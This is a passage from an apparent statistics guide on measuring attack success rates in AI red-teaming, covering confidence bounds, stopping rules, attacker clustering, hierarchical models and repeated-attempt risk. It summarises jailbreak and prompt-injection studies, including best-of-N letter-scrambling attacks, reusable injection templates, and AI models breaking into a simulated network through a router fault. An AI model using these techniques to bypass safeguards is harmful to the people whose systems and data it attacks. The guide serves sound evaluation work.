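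The second analyst's interval after five sessions is far narrower than the flat-prior interval, so a reader could mistake it for the result of a much larger test. An informative prior can be reasonable if it comes from real data, such as earlier tests of a similar system by similar attackers. Otherwise, the team should report the flat-prior interval first, then show how far other priors would move it.

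### When nothing succeeds

A test with no successes still limits how high the true rate can plausibly be. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* trials fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. As *p* rises, this probability falls, and at some point a clean result becomes too unlikely to be a plausible explanation. Setting the limit at 5% gives

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

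If an attack fails in all 20 of 20 sessions, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 14%, because an attack that worked more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

You can also approximate *p* without a calculator. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), and the right side is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

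| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

The shortcut is too pessimistic for very small tests and accurate from about 20 trials on. To halve the bound, a team has to double the number of trials without seeing a single success.

Software often gives a higher figure than this formula. For 0 of 20, the upper limit of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 17%, because that interval allows 2.5% for error on each side. When nothing has succeeded, the lower limit is zero and can't be wrong, so it makes sense to put the whole 5% on the upper side, which gives 14%. Either figure is valid, but a team should choose one beforehand and label it as a one-sided or two-sided limit.

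The upper bound of 14% is not a best guess, because lower true rates, including zero, fit 20 failures better. A Bayesian upper bound for 0 of 20 also depends on the prior. With the flat prior it is 13%, almost the same, but the analyst who trusts the defences gets 7%.

Seven of the ten attackers in the exercise failed in all six of their sessions. Six failures put the upper bound on each person's success rate at 39%. An attacker who normally wins one session in three could plausibly fail six times in a row. How much a longer run of failures shows about safety depends on the attackers' effort and skill.

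### When everything succeeds

The same reasoning gives a lower bound when every trial succeeds. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* succeed with probability *p*^*n*, and setting that equal to 0.05 gives the bound *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

A recent example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by AISI. It has strong defences and, unlike AISI's earlier test networks, no deliberately planted way in. AI models had to take control of the network's research systems without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

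The 95% lower bound is 78% for 12 of 12 and 76% for 11 of 11, so a 100% observed success rate is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving that run out is reasonable if the problem had nothing to do with what the model was doing. Counting it as a failure would make the result 11 of 12 and drop the lower bound to 66%. With so few runs, this one decision moves the bound by ten points, so testers should always report how many runs they excluded and why.

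These bounds apply to new runs of the same model on the same network with the same settings. AISI tested only one well-defended network, so the bounds don't apply to such networks in general.

The range also had a misconfigured router, according to an AISI explanation quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The router let a model make its connections look as if they came from inside the network, so the models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

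No interval calculated from these runs can account for that fault, because every run had the same router and the same head start. If GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in 1,200 runs out of 1,200, the lower bound would have risen to 99.8%, but it would still apply only to a network with the fault. On a correctly configured network, the success rate might also be near 100% or might be much lower, and more runs on the faulty network could not show which.

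Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes AISI's plan to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with a foothold already inside.

Other conditions that all the runs shared raise the same problem. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation. All of these probably made success easier than it would be against a real company. But Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in. AISI also expects that a bigger budget or better supporting software could improve the models' results. These conditions don't all bias the result in the same direction, and the 78% doesn't account for any of them.

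### How stopping rules change the interval

A confidence interval depends partly on results that a team could have had but didn't, and those depend on when the team planned to stop. Suppose two teams each run 20 sessions and succeed only in the last one. If the first team had planned to run 20 sessions and the second had planned to continue until its first success, their intervals can differ even though their results are the same.

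The first team's upper limit is 25%, the success rate at which 20 sessions would have a 2.5% probability of producing zero or one success. The second team stopped at its first success, so only the number of sessions could vary. Its upper limit is about 18%, the rate at which the first success would have a 2.5% probability of taking 20 sessions or more. That requires the first 19 sessions to fail, so (1 − *p*)^19 = 0.025. The lower limit is 0.1% for both teams.

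The limits differ because the first team's plan allowed more ways to get a result this low. Its one success could have come in any of the 20 sessions, or not at all, while the second team's success could come only at the end.

Stopping at the first success also inflates the estimated success rate. Suppose that attacks succeed 15% of the time and many teams each stop at their first success and report one divided by the number of sessions they ran. About 15% of the teams succeed in their first session and report 100%, and the average reported rate is 33%, more than twice the true one. A reader who sees "one success in three sessions" therefore needs to know whether the team had planned to run three sessions.

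Teams can also mislead themselves by recalculating the interval as results come in and stopping when it looks convincing. Each new calculation is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe showed in 1969 that, for normally distributed data, computing an ordinary 95% interval after each of ten equal batches gives about a 19% chance that at least one of the ten misses the true value. A developer who stops testing at the first reassuring interval, or an attacker who stops at the first alarming one, will tend to pick the intervals that miss.

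Bayesian intervals don't depend on the stopping rule in this way. With the flat prior, both 20-session teams get a credible interval of 1% to 24%, because the formula uses only the successes and failures they saw. Many Bayesians consider this a major advantage, since it seems odd for identical results to mean different things because of what a team intended. The usual objection is that a tester can keep going until the credible interval excludes a particular true rate, and will succeed more than 5% of the time. Bayesians answer that the interval still contains the true rate 95% of the time when averaged over possible rates, weighted by the prior. Whether that is good enough depends on how far the reader trusts the prior, which affects the interval most when there are few trials.

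### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

A team that wants to decide when to stop as results come in can use a confidence sequence, which gives an updated range for the true rate after each session. There is at least a 95% chance that all of these ranges contain the true rate, so testers can stop at any time, for any reason, and report the latest one. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967.

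One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a proposed success rate, at odds that would be fair if the rate were correct. The gambler starts with $1 and never borrows. A theorem that Ville proved in 1939 implies that, if the rate is correct, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts. So the tester rules out every rate against which the gambler has reached $20 and keeps the others.

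If the gambler spreads the first dollar evenly over all the alternative rates, the tester keeps every rate at which the probability of exactly *s* successes in *n* sessions is more than 1 / (20 × (*n* + 1)). For 9 successes in 60 sessions, the cutoff is 1/1,220 and the range is 4% to 33%, about 1.6 times as wide as the Wilson interval of 8% to 26%. The team would need roughly three times as many sessions to get a range as narrow as that Wilson interval. For one success in 20 sessions, the upper limit is 34%, compared with 25% for the team that planned 20 sessions and 18% for the team that stopped at its first success.

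A compromise is to check the results only at a few planned points. A team that checks after 20, 40 and 60 sessions can divide the 5% error allowance by three and use a 98.3% interval each time. For 9 of 60, the Wilson interval then runs from 7% to 29%. The team can stop at any of the three checks but not in between.

Other methods stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a Bayesian version that keeps testing items where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates have become precise or stable. In one evaluation with 200 items and ten planned repeats of each, it removed between 57% and 97% of the trials. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues also call for sequential testing of AI models. On a public leaderboard for models that handle images and text, they cut computation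 by 80% while allowing an interval width of 2.5 percentage points.

These savings come from large automated benchmarks, and a team with a few dozen sessions should expect much smaller ones. Precision rules also need care when successes are rare, because most intervals are narrowest when the observed success rate is near zero. An early run of failures can make a test look precise and end it before the first success. Pilditch's method is more cautious with weak models, where rare successes matter most. The textbook interval always has zero width after one session, so the rule would stop every test at that point if it used that interval.

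## Allowing for attackers of different skill

The Wilson interval of 8% to 26% for the ten-attacker exercise assumes that all 60 sessions are independent, which is hard to believe given the results. If every attacker had the same 15% chance in every session, the chance that any of the ten would win all six of their sessions would be about 1 in 9,000. Attacker A did so, while seven others won none. Sessions by the same person tend to turn out alike, so the team would learn less from a seventh session with A than from a first session with someone new.

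### Treating the attacker as the unit

The simplest remedy is to compute each attacker's success rate and analyse those ten numbers, which are 100%, 33%, 17% and seven zeros. Their average is still 15%, and their standard deviation is 32 percentage points. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 10 points, more than twice the 4.6 points calculated by treating the sessions as independent.

The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures how alike one attacker's sessions are. It is the share of the variance between single sessions that comes from differences between attackers, and it runs from 0 to 1. Using the two variances from the first section, ρ = *B*/(*B* + *W*), where *B* is the variance from differences between attackers and *W* is the variance from chance within a session.

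1. Measure the spread of the ten rates. Their squared differences from 0.15 add up to 0.914, and dividing by nine (one less than the number of attackers) gives 0.1015.
2. Measure the chance variation within attackers. An attacker with success rate *r* over six sessions contributes *r*(1 − *r*) × 6/5, which is 0.267 for the second attacker in the table, 0.167 for the third and zero for everyone else. The average over all ten is *W* = 0.0433.
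3. Remove chance from the spread. Each rate averages six sessions, so chance adds 0.0433/6 = 0.0072 to the spread. That leaves *B* = 0.1015 − 0.0072 = 0.0943.
4. Divide. ρ = *B* / (*B* + *W*) = 0.0943 / 0.1376 = 0.69.

With *m* sessions per attacker, clustering multiplies the variance of the overall success rate by the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 5 × 0.69 = 4.4

Dividing 60 sessions by 4.4 gives an effective sample size of about 14, so the 60 sessions carry about as much information about attackers in general as 14 sessions with 14 different people. With 14 trials instead of 60, the Wilson interval around 15% widens to 4–41%.

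More sessions with the same ten attackers would hardly help. As the number of sessions per attacker grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of attackers divided by ρ, which is about 15 here. A thousand sessions each would therefore add the equivalent of one independent trial. Spreading the 60 sessions over 20 attackers, three each, would raise the effective sample size to 25.

Leaving out one attacker at a time shows that the 15% success rate depends heavily on attacker A. Without A, the rate is 3 of 54, or 5.6%. Without any one of the others, it stays between 13% and 17%. A's results still belong in the data, since they may be the most important finding of the exercise. But if one attacker in ten is like A, a new team of ten has a 35% chance of including nobody like A, and its expected success rate against the same system would be about 6%. The team has a 39% chance of including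 one such attacker, for an expected rate of about 15%, and a 26% chance of including two or more, for an expected rate of about 24% or higher.

### What a hierarchical model adds

The team could estimate each attacker's true success rate with a hierarchical model, also called a multilevel or mixed model. The model assumes that the attackers' true rates come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the attackers together, and then pulls each person's estimate towards the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It is a compromise between using only each person's own results, which would put A at 100% and seven people at exactly zero based on six sessions each, and giving everyone the overall 15%, which would ignore obvious differences.

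The beta-binomial model is the simplest version for counts of successes. Each attacker's true rate comes from a beta distribution with settings *a* and *b*, and each session is then a coin flip at that attacker's rate. For an attacker with *s* successes in *n* sessions, the estimate is

(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

This is the Bayesian formula from the previous section, with imaginary successes and failures added to the real ones. In a hierarchical model, the other attackers' results determine how many imaginary trials to add. For a beta distribution, ρ equals 1 / (*a* + *b* + 1), where *a* + *b* is the number of imaginary trials. The more alike the attackers are, the smaller ρ is, so the model adds more imaginary trials and moves each attacker's estimate closer to the group average.

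The settings that best fit the ten attackers are about *a* = 0.09 and *b* = 0.43, which imply an average success rate of 17% and a ρ of 0.66. The table compares these estimates with those for a smaller spread of skill (ρ = 0.25).

| Attacker | Own rate | Pooled, ρ = 0.66 | Pooled, ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 93% | 70% |
| B | 33% | 32% | 26% |
| C | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| D to J | 0% | 1% | 4% |

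At the best fit, the model adds only about half an imaginary session to each person's six real ones, so the estimates hardly change. At ρ = 0.25, it adds three imaginary sessions, and A's estimate drops by 30 points.

The UK's AI Security Institute has published a framework and software for such models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES* that "flat" models, which ignore the grouping of the data, overestimate effects and produce overconfident conclusions. Their framework handles several levels at once, such as repeated attempts within questions, questions within topics and topics within domains. They recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. By their rule of thumb, conventional tests need at least 20 to 30 data points per group, and the ten-attacker exercise has six. The framework takes more work, because the analyst has to choose priors, fit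 the model by simulation and check that the simulation has converged.

The same approach is useful whenever people take part repeatedly. *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of AI tutoring systems, had participants playing learners use each system several times. It used hierarchical regressions to avoid overstating the certainty of its results.

US guidance is consistent with this. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also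 allow for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

The distinction Keller and colleagues draw for questions also applies to attackers, where predictions can be about these ten or about new ones. NIST's comparison of methods applies here too. A simple average gives valid intervals for the wider population, while a mixed model gives narrower ones but requires more assumptions. A red team can therefore start with the ten individual rates and their standard error of 10 points, then use the model to see how much its assumptions would narrow the interval.

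A mixed model also separates sources of variation that an average combines. In NIST's example, a set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two kinds of task, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether an argument is logically valid. Their results on the table problems were more consistent within each question, but varied more between questions, than their results on the logic problems. Similarly, two red teams could both report a 15% success rate when one had ten attackers who each won occasionally and the other got most of its wins from one attacker who nearly always won.

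### Why ten attackers barely show the spread of skill

A hierarchical model estimates the distribution of skill from the attackers, so ten attackers provide ten data points for that estimate, however many sessions they run. In this exercise, most of the information comes from attacker A. If we recalculate ρ without A, it falls from 0.69 to 0.11.

The beta-binomial fit shows the same problem. An approximate 95% interval for ρ runs from 0.25 to 0.94, so the 60 sessions could be equivalent to as many as 27 independent trials or as few as 11. The interval around an estimate of 15% would be 6% to 33% with 27 trials and 4% to 45% with 11. The figure of 14 trials is a reasonable middle value, but it is too uncertain to treat as a measurement.

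Predictions about new attackers depend even more on the spread. About 16% of new attackers would win more than half of their sessions at the best fit, but only 4% would at ρ = 0.25. The data are not enough to distinguish these two cases with any confidence, although a developer expecting a thousand attackers would plan very differently for 160 strong ones than for 40.

A Bayesian version still has this difficulty, because it requires a prior for the spread of skill, and with ten attackers that prior can noticeably affect the answer. Partial pooling does steady estimates when data are scarce, as Luettgau and colleagues say, but it does so partly through the prior and the assumed shape of the distribution. A team with so few attackers should fit the model with at least two plausible priors for the spread and see whether its conclusion changes.

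The model also assumes that attackers' success rates follow a particular curve, such as a beta distribution. You can't check this assumption by running more sessions. At the best fit, the curve has most attackers near zero, a smaller group near 100% and few in between. A different curve could fit the results from ten people equally well and imply a different number of experts.

The other assumption is that future attackers come from the same population as the ten. Recruits are rarely a random sample of the people who might attack a system. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a new defence and asked them to describe their experience as new, part-time or full-time. Most had tried jailbreaking before, and not everyone invited took part. Results from such a pool could overstate what ordinary users would achieve and understate what a well-funded criminal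 group would. A hierarchical model cannot correct for a kind of attacker missing from the data, and even a random team of ten has a 6% chance of including no one of a kind that makes up a quarter of the population.

### Separating skill from difficulty

An attacker's success rate depends on the goals as well as on skill. Someone who wins half of their sessions on easy goals may be weaker than someone who wins a third on hard ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates both at once. In the simplest model, each attacker has a skill, each goal has a difficulty, and

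probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

When an attacker's skill equals the difficulty, the attacker wins half the time. An attacker whose skill is one unit above the difficulty wins 73% of the time, and one whose skill is two units below it wins 12% of the time.

Stanford AIMS Lab applies the statistical model to the defender, replacing skill with an AI model's robustness and difficulty with an attack's strength. It also adds a third quantity, discrimination, which multiplies the gap between robustness and strength. An attack with high discrimination sharply separates robust models from weak ones. Weak attacks reveal little about which of two strong models is more robust, because almost every model resists them. Once researchers have estimated strength and discrimination for a large bank of attacks, they can use a broad selection for screening or only strong attacks for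 a detailed test. Either way, they can score new models on the same scale.

The method needs experts and newcomers to attack some of the same goals. If the experts attack only one set of goals and the newcomers only another, and both groups win half the time, there is no way to tell whether the experts are better or their goals are easier. Overlap would let the model correct for some people taking on harder goals. Its estimates could still be wrong if people picked goals where they had a special advantage, as when a chemist attacks only chemistry goals, because the model gives each person a single skill level for all goals.

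The ten-attacker data are far too thin to estimate skill and difficulty. The table covers one system and lists no goals, so it contains no difficulties to estimate. Even if it listed goals, an attacker who wins every session would have no finite skill estimate, because a higher skill always fits a perfect record slightly better. The seven who never won would have none either, because a lower skill always fits their records slightly better. Only two of the ten attackers have both successes and failures. A prior would produce finite estimates for the other eight, but those estimates would largely depend on the prior.

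A small team can prepare for later analysis by giving every attacker a few of the same goals and recording who attempted what. It should wait to fit item response models until most attackers and most goals have both successes and failures. It should wait even longer to add a discrimination parameter, because that requires enough data to estimate how sharply each goal separates skilled attackers from less skilled ones, as well as how hard the goal is.

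### What a large open competition can tell us

Even the prompt injection competition described earlier may not provide enough data to solve all these problems. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for a $40,000 prize pool and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

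The dataset contains much less information than its size suggests because a few people made most of the attempts. The 50 most active people made about 88% of them, roughly 4,800 each, while the other 414 made about 80 each. When groups differ in size, the design effect depends on the average group size weighted by attempts, which here is at least 4,200. Even if ρ were only 0.01, the design effect would be about 43, and the 272,000 attempts would be worth about 6,300 independent ones. The 95% interval around the overall rate of 3.2% would widen from less than 0.1 percentage points on either side to about 0.4.

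Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for attempts against agents that use tools. The interval is about as wide as we would expect if every attempt were independent. It is suitable for describing these attempts, but too narrow for predicting what another group of participants would achieve.

A single person's discovery can also change the results a lot. The researchers found that one attack template worked, with only small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. One participant supplied all the successful attacks in the group based on this template. Each of the next three groups also came entirely from one person, a different one each time. Successes against some models rose sharply around the time participants discovered such templates. Without those four people, several models might have looked safer.

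Participants could choose their targets, which can distort the measured success rates. Suppose two models are equally secure, with experts succeeding in 10% of attempts on either one and newcomers in 1%. If experts make 80% of the attempts on the first model and 20% on the second, the measured rates are 8.2% and 2.8%, entirely because the two models faced different mixes of attackers.

To limit this, the organisers hid the models' names behind aliases that differed for each participant, and the model selected by default was effectively random. Participants therefore couldn't seek out a model reputed to be weak. They could still learn from experience which alias was easy to break and stay with it, or reuse a trick that had worked on one model against another.

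Dziemian and colleagues found that most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers, and that a model's success rate wasn't clearly related to how many it attracted. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the models faced the same mix of skill and effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000. A distortion as large as the one in the invented example could easily explain a small difference between neighbours in the ranking, but it would take a much larger one to explain the seventeenfold difference between these two models' success rates.

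Participants also chose which attempts to submit for judging after seeing the agent's reply, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate is 3.2% of all attempts, counting unsubmitted ones as failures, but 12.8% of submissions. A cautious participant who submits only near-certain successes would have a higher success rate per submission without being more skilled.

### When the attackers are AI systems

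An AI attacker can repeat the same attack many times without getting tired or remembering earlier runs, so we can measure how much a single attacker's results vary. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four older models 100 times each, with the same instructions, against the same deliberately vulnerable server, which had three services to break into. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen coding model in 25.

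We can learn little about the Qwen model from a single run. It broke into no services in 21 runs, one in 18, two in 36 and all three in 25. Earlier studies of AI attackers typically ran each model one to ten times. If GPT-4o-mini's true rate of full success is 56%, a study with five runs has a 12% chance of recording at most one full success. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs per model and target, which still leaves an interval of about 18 percentage points on either side of a rate near 50%.

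If we treat the four models as four attackers, ρ is about 0.23, so most of the variation between runs comes from chance within a model. Repeated runs therefore tell us more than they did in the invented exercise, but only up to a point. For a claim about other AI attackers, the design effect with 100 runs per model is about 23, so the 400 runs give about as much information as 17 independent runs. These figures are rough, because there are only four models and a researcher chose them rather than sampling them at random.

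Repeated runs can also share a fault. Anthropic's service was overloaded during the Claude runs, and the attack program didn't retry failed requests, which cut short 39 of the 100 runs. The share of runs that broke into the web service fell from 84% in the first 50 to 54% in the last 50. An early draft of the study counted the errors as safety refusals.

All 58 Claude runs without such an error succeeded in full, so the 61% reflects the outage more than the model. Erdem found this by reading the logs; an interval around 61 of 100 would not have revealed it. Claude also ran by mistake at a higher temperature than the other three models, which complicates any comparison of how varied their attacks were.

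### How instructions change what a red team finds

Part of what looks like an attacker's skill may come from the instructions the attacker received. In the study of red-team instructions mentioned earlier, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found 13 ways instructions differ, including length, examples and how specific they are about the harm. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions, covering three kinds of harm at three levels of detail.

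The differences in success rate were moderate. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. Attacks succeeded less often with medium-length instructions (14.9%) than with short (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%).

More detail about the harm had no consistent effect on the success rate. For physical harm, the rate fell from 14.6% with the broadest instructions to 12.5% with the most specific, perhaps because naming a dangerous goal triggers refusals. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level of detail and then rose to 22.7%.

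The researchers used a mixed model like those described above, with separate terms for the target model, the kind of harm and the original set of instructions. A typical change of target model multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm by about 1.24. The kind of harm the attacker was told to look for therefore mattered nearly as much as which model it attacked.

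The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than one might expect from 20,812 usable attacks. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, but whether instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison therefore rests on only five sets of instructions, which may differ in many other ways. They found the same patterns when a stronger model wrote the attacks, but that replication started from the same five originals, so it can't rule out that those other differences explain the patterns.

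Human attackers may also respond to instructions differently than a program does. Still, if a team briefs its experts and newcomers differently, it can't tell how much of the gap in their results comes from skill.

### The average attacker, the best one or the one feared

A success rate of 15% does not describe most of the ten people in the exercise well. The team has to decide whose success matters before it reports one overall figure.

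The average attacker is the right choice when the harm grows with the number of successful attacks, as it does when thousands of ordinary users try to get a chatbot to insult people. Recruiting more people makes the average more precise without pushing it up or down, so exercises of different sizes can estimate the same quantity. But a large number of unskilled recruits can make a system look safe. If the team had added 40 people who never won, the average would have dropped from 15% to 3%, even though attacker A would still have won every session.

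The reason to focus on the best attacker is that one success may be enough. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models and reported the highest success rate against each target, because a single strong attacker can breach a system. In the prompt injection competition, only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants achieved the attacker's goal at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, which matters more to someone who has to protect all 37.

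The trouble with the best result is that it depends on how many people the team recruits. The table shows what would have happened on average if the team had picked a smaller group at random from the same ten attackers.

| Attackers picked | Expected average rate | Expected best rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 15% | 41% |
| 5 | 15% | 62% |
| 10 | 15% | 100% |

The best success rate rises as the group grows because each new attacker can raise the maximum but never lower it. A larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional, and it also gives more people a chance to be lucky. Luck alone can have a large effect. If all ten attackers had a true success rate of 15% and six sessions each, the best of them would be expected to win 39% of their sessions. Readers can't interpret a best result unless the team also reports the number of attackers and how many sessions each one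 had.

The luck also affects any interval for the best attacker. If the team had picked A in advance, six wins out of six would give a 95% lower bound of 61% on A's win rate. But the team noticed A only because A did best out of ten. Dividing the 5% error allowance by ten corrects for this and lowers the bound to 41%, which is cautious but still almost three times the average.

The sample may not include the kind of attacker a developer fears most. A random group of ten people has only a 10% chance of including someone of a type that makes up 1% of the population, and even a random group of 464 has only a 37% chance of including someone of a type that makes up 0.1%. For threats such as a state intelligence agency, the most feared attacker is the one that matters, and neither the average nor the best result in the sample measures what that attacker could do.

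One way to estimate this attacker's success rate is to extrapolate from weaker attackers. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* found that success rose with the attacking model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, and fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's. It used this trend to forecast how well human red-teamers would do, assigning them a fixed score on the same test. The forecast depends on the score capturing what makes a person good at breaking into AI systems. The score probably doesn't reflect patience, money or inside knowledge, which may be what makes the feared attacker dangerous.

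Testing with people who resemble the feared attacker is more convincing, even if the team can recruit only a few. In Kaur's invented example, a skilled campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless replies in a row to do the same, if an unsafe system gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one to one in 2,000. But skill alone isn't enough, because an attacker who breaks 90% of both safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence of which kind they faced.

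In the invented exercise, a developer worried about casual misuse could use the average of 15% and its interval of 4% to 41%. If the developer is instead worried about one determined expert, they should assume that someone like attacker A will succeed, and spend any remaining budget on recruiting more attackers to find out how common such people are.

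## Estimating the risk from repeated attempts

The ten attackers in the exercise had six sessions each, but a real attacker may come back fifty times or run a program that makes ten thousand attempts. If every attempt has the same probability of success, *p*, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

This formula overestimates the risk even in the invented exercise. With *p* at 15%, it predicts that 62% of attackers will get in within six sessions, but only 30% did.

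Real tests show similar gaps. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its report on tests of the model, includes one by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan took attacks from a contest among thousands of expert red-teamers, kept those that worked on several models, and measured how often an attacker succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100.

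The table adds newer prompt injection results, all from tests without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds against such attacks. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5 (July 2026), and the last row comes from the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026).

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts (*k*) | Formula | Observed |
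|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, contest attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, contest attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, contest attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, web browsing | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.3% | 200 | 100% | 77.5% |

VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.5 figures as coding results, but they match the results for Gray Swan's contest attacks. In Anthropic's separate coding test of Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, the attack success rate was 0.3% after one attempt and 10% after 200.

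### Why the curve flattens

The formula applies one average rate to every goal, although some goals are much easier than others. In the web browsing test, attackers made ten attempts against Opus 5 in each of 129 scenarios. About 48 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, all in the same 11 scenarios, where attackers succeeded more than four times out of ten. Successes were even more concentrated in a test where Opus 5 operated a computer by mouse and keyboard. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, whereas the formula would have predicted successes in about nine.

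Attackers achieve the easy goals in early attempts, so the goals left for later attempts are harder. Between the tenth and the hundredth attempt on Opus 4.5, attackers achieved 44% of the goals they had not achieved in the first ten. That is about 0.65% per attempt, compared with 4.7% for the first attempt. For a given average success rate, any difference in difficulty between goals lowers the share that attackers achieve at least once in *k* attempts. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on that share, provided that attackers don't learn from their failures.

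The formula can look accurate when successes are rare and *k* is small. Gray Swan's newer set of contest attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 5 of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. The formula then predicts 0.7% after ten attempts and 1.0% after fifteen, which match the rates Anthropic reports. But at such low rates attackers achieve almost no goal more than once, so differences between goals have little effect on the curve. The differences still exist, since attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases where the model operated a computer by mouse and keyboard and in 0.0% of cases where it used other tools. The formula would predict 50% after a thousand attempts, but the results from the first fifteen don't support that prediction.

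### A better formula

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) describes a program that kept rewriting a forbidden request with scrambled letters and random capitals until the model answered. With up to 10,000 versions of each request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. The success rate followed a nearly straight line when plotted against the number of versions on suitable logarithmic scales. The slope depended on the model and the attack, and nobody could predict it.

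*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the straight line by assuming that each goal has its own success probability and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, the curve used earlier for attackers of different skill. Its two settings, called *a* and *b* earlier, are α and β here.

Suppose an attacker has already failed *j* times at a goal. By the updating formula from the earlier sections, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is

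α / (α + β + *j*)

This chance shrinks as failures accumulate, because each failure is evidence that the goal is hard. The share of goals that survive *N* attempts is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

(β / (α + β)) × ((β + 1) / (α + β + 1)) × … × ((β + *N* − 1) / (α + β + *N* − 1))

When *j* is large, an attempt removes a fraction of about α/*j* of the remaining goals. Adding up these fractions between *N* and 2*N* attempts gives about α × ln 2, so doubling the number of attempts multiplies the surviving share by 2^(−α). The same holds for any other multiple, which means that

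share still unbroken ≈ *C* × *N*^(−α)

where *C* is a constant that depends on α and β. (In full, it is Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the factorial function extended to fractions.)

α reflects how many goals are nearly impossible. If α is 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth of the remaining goals unbroken. If α is 0.25, they leave 56% unbroken. A small α therefore means that risk grows slowly. Feng and colleagues say the opposite in one passage, but their formula supports this reading.

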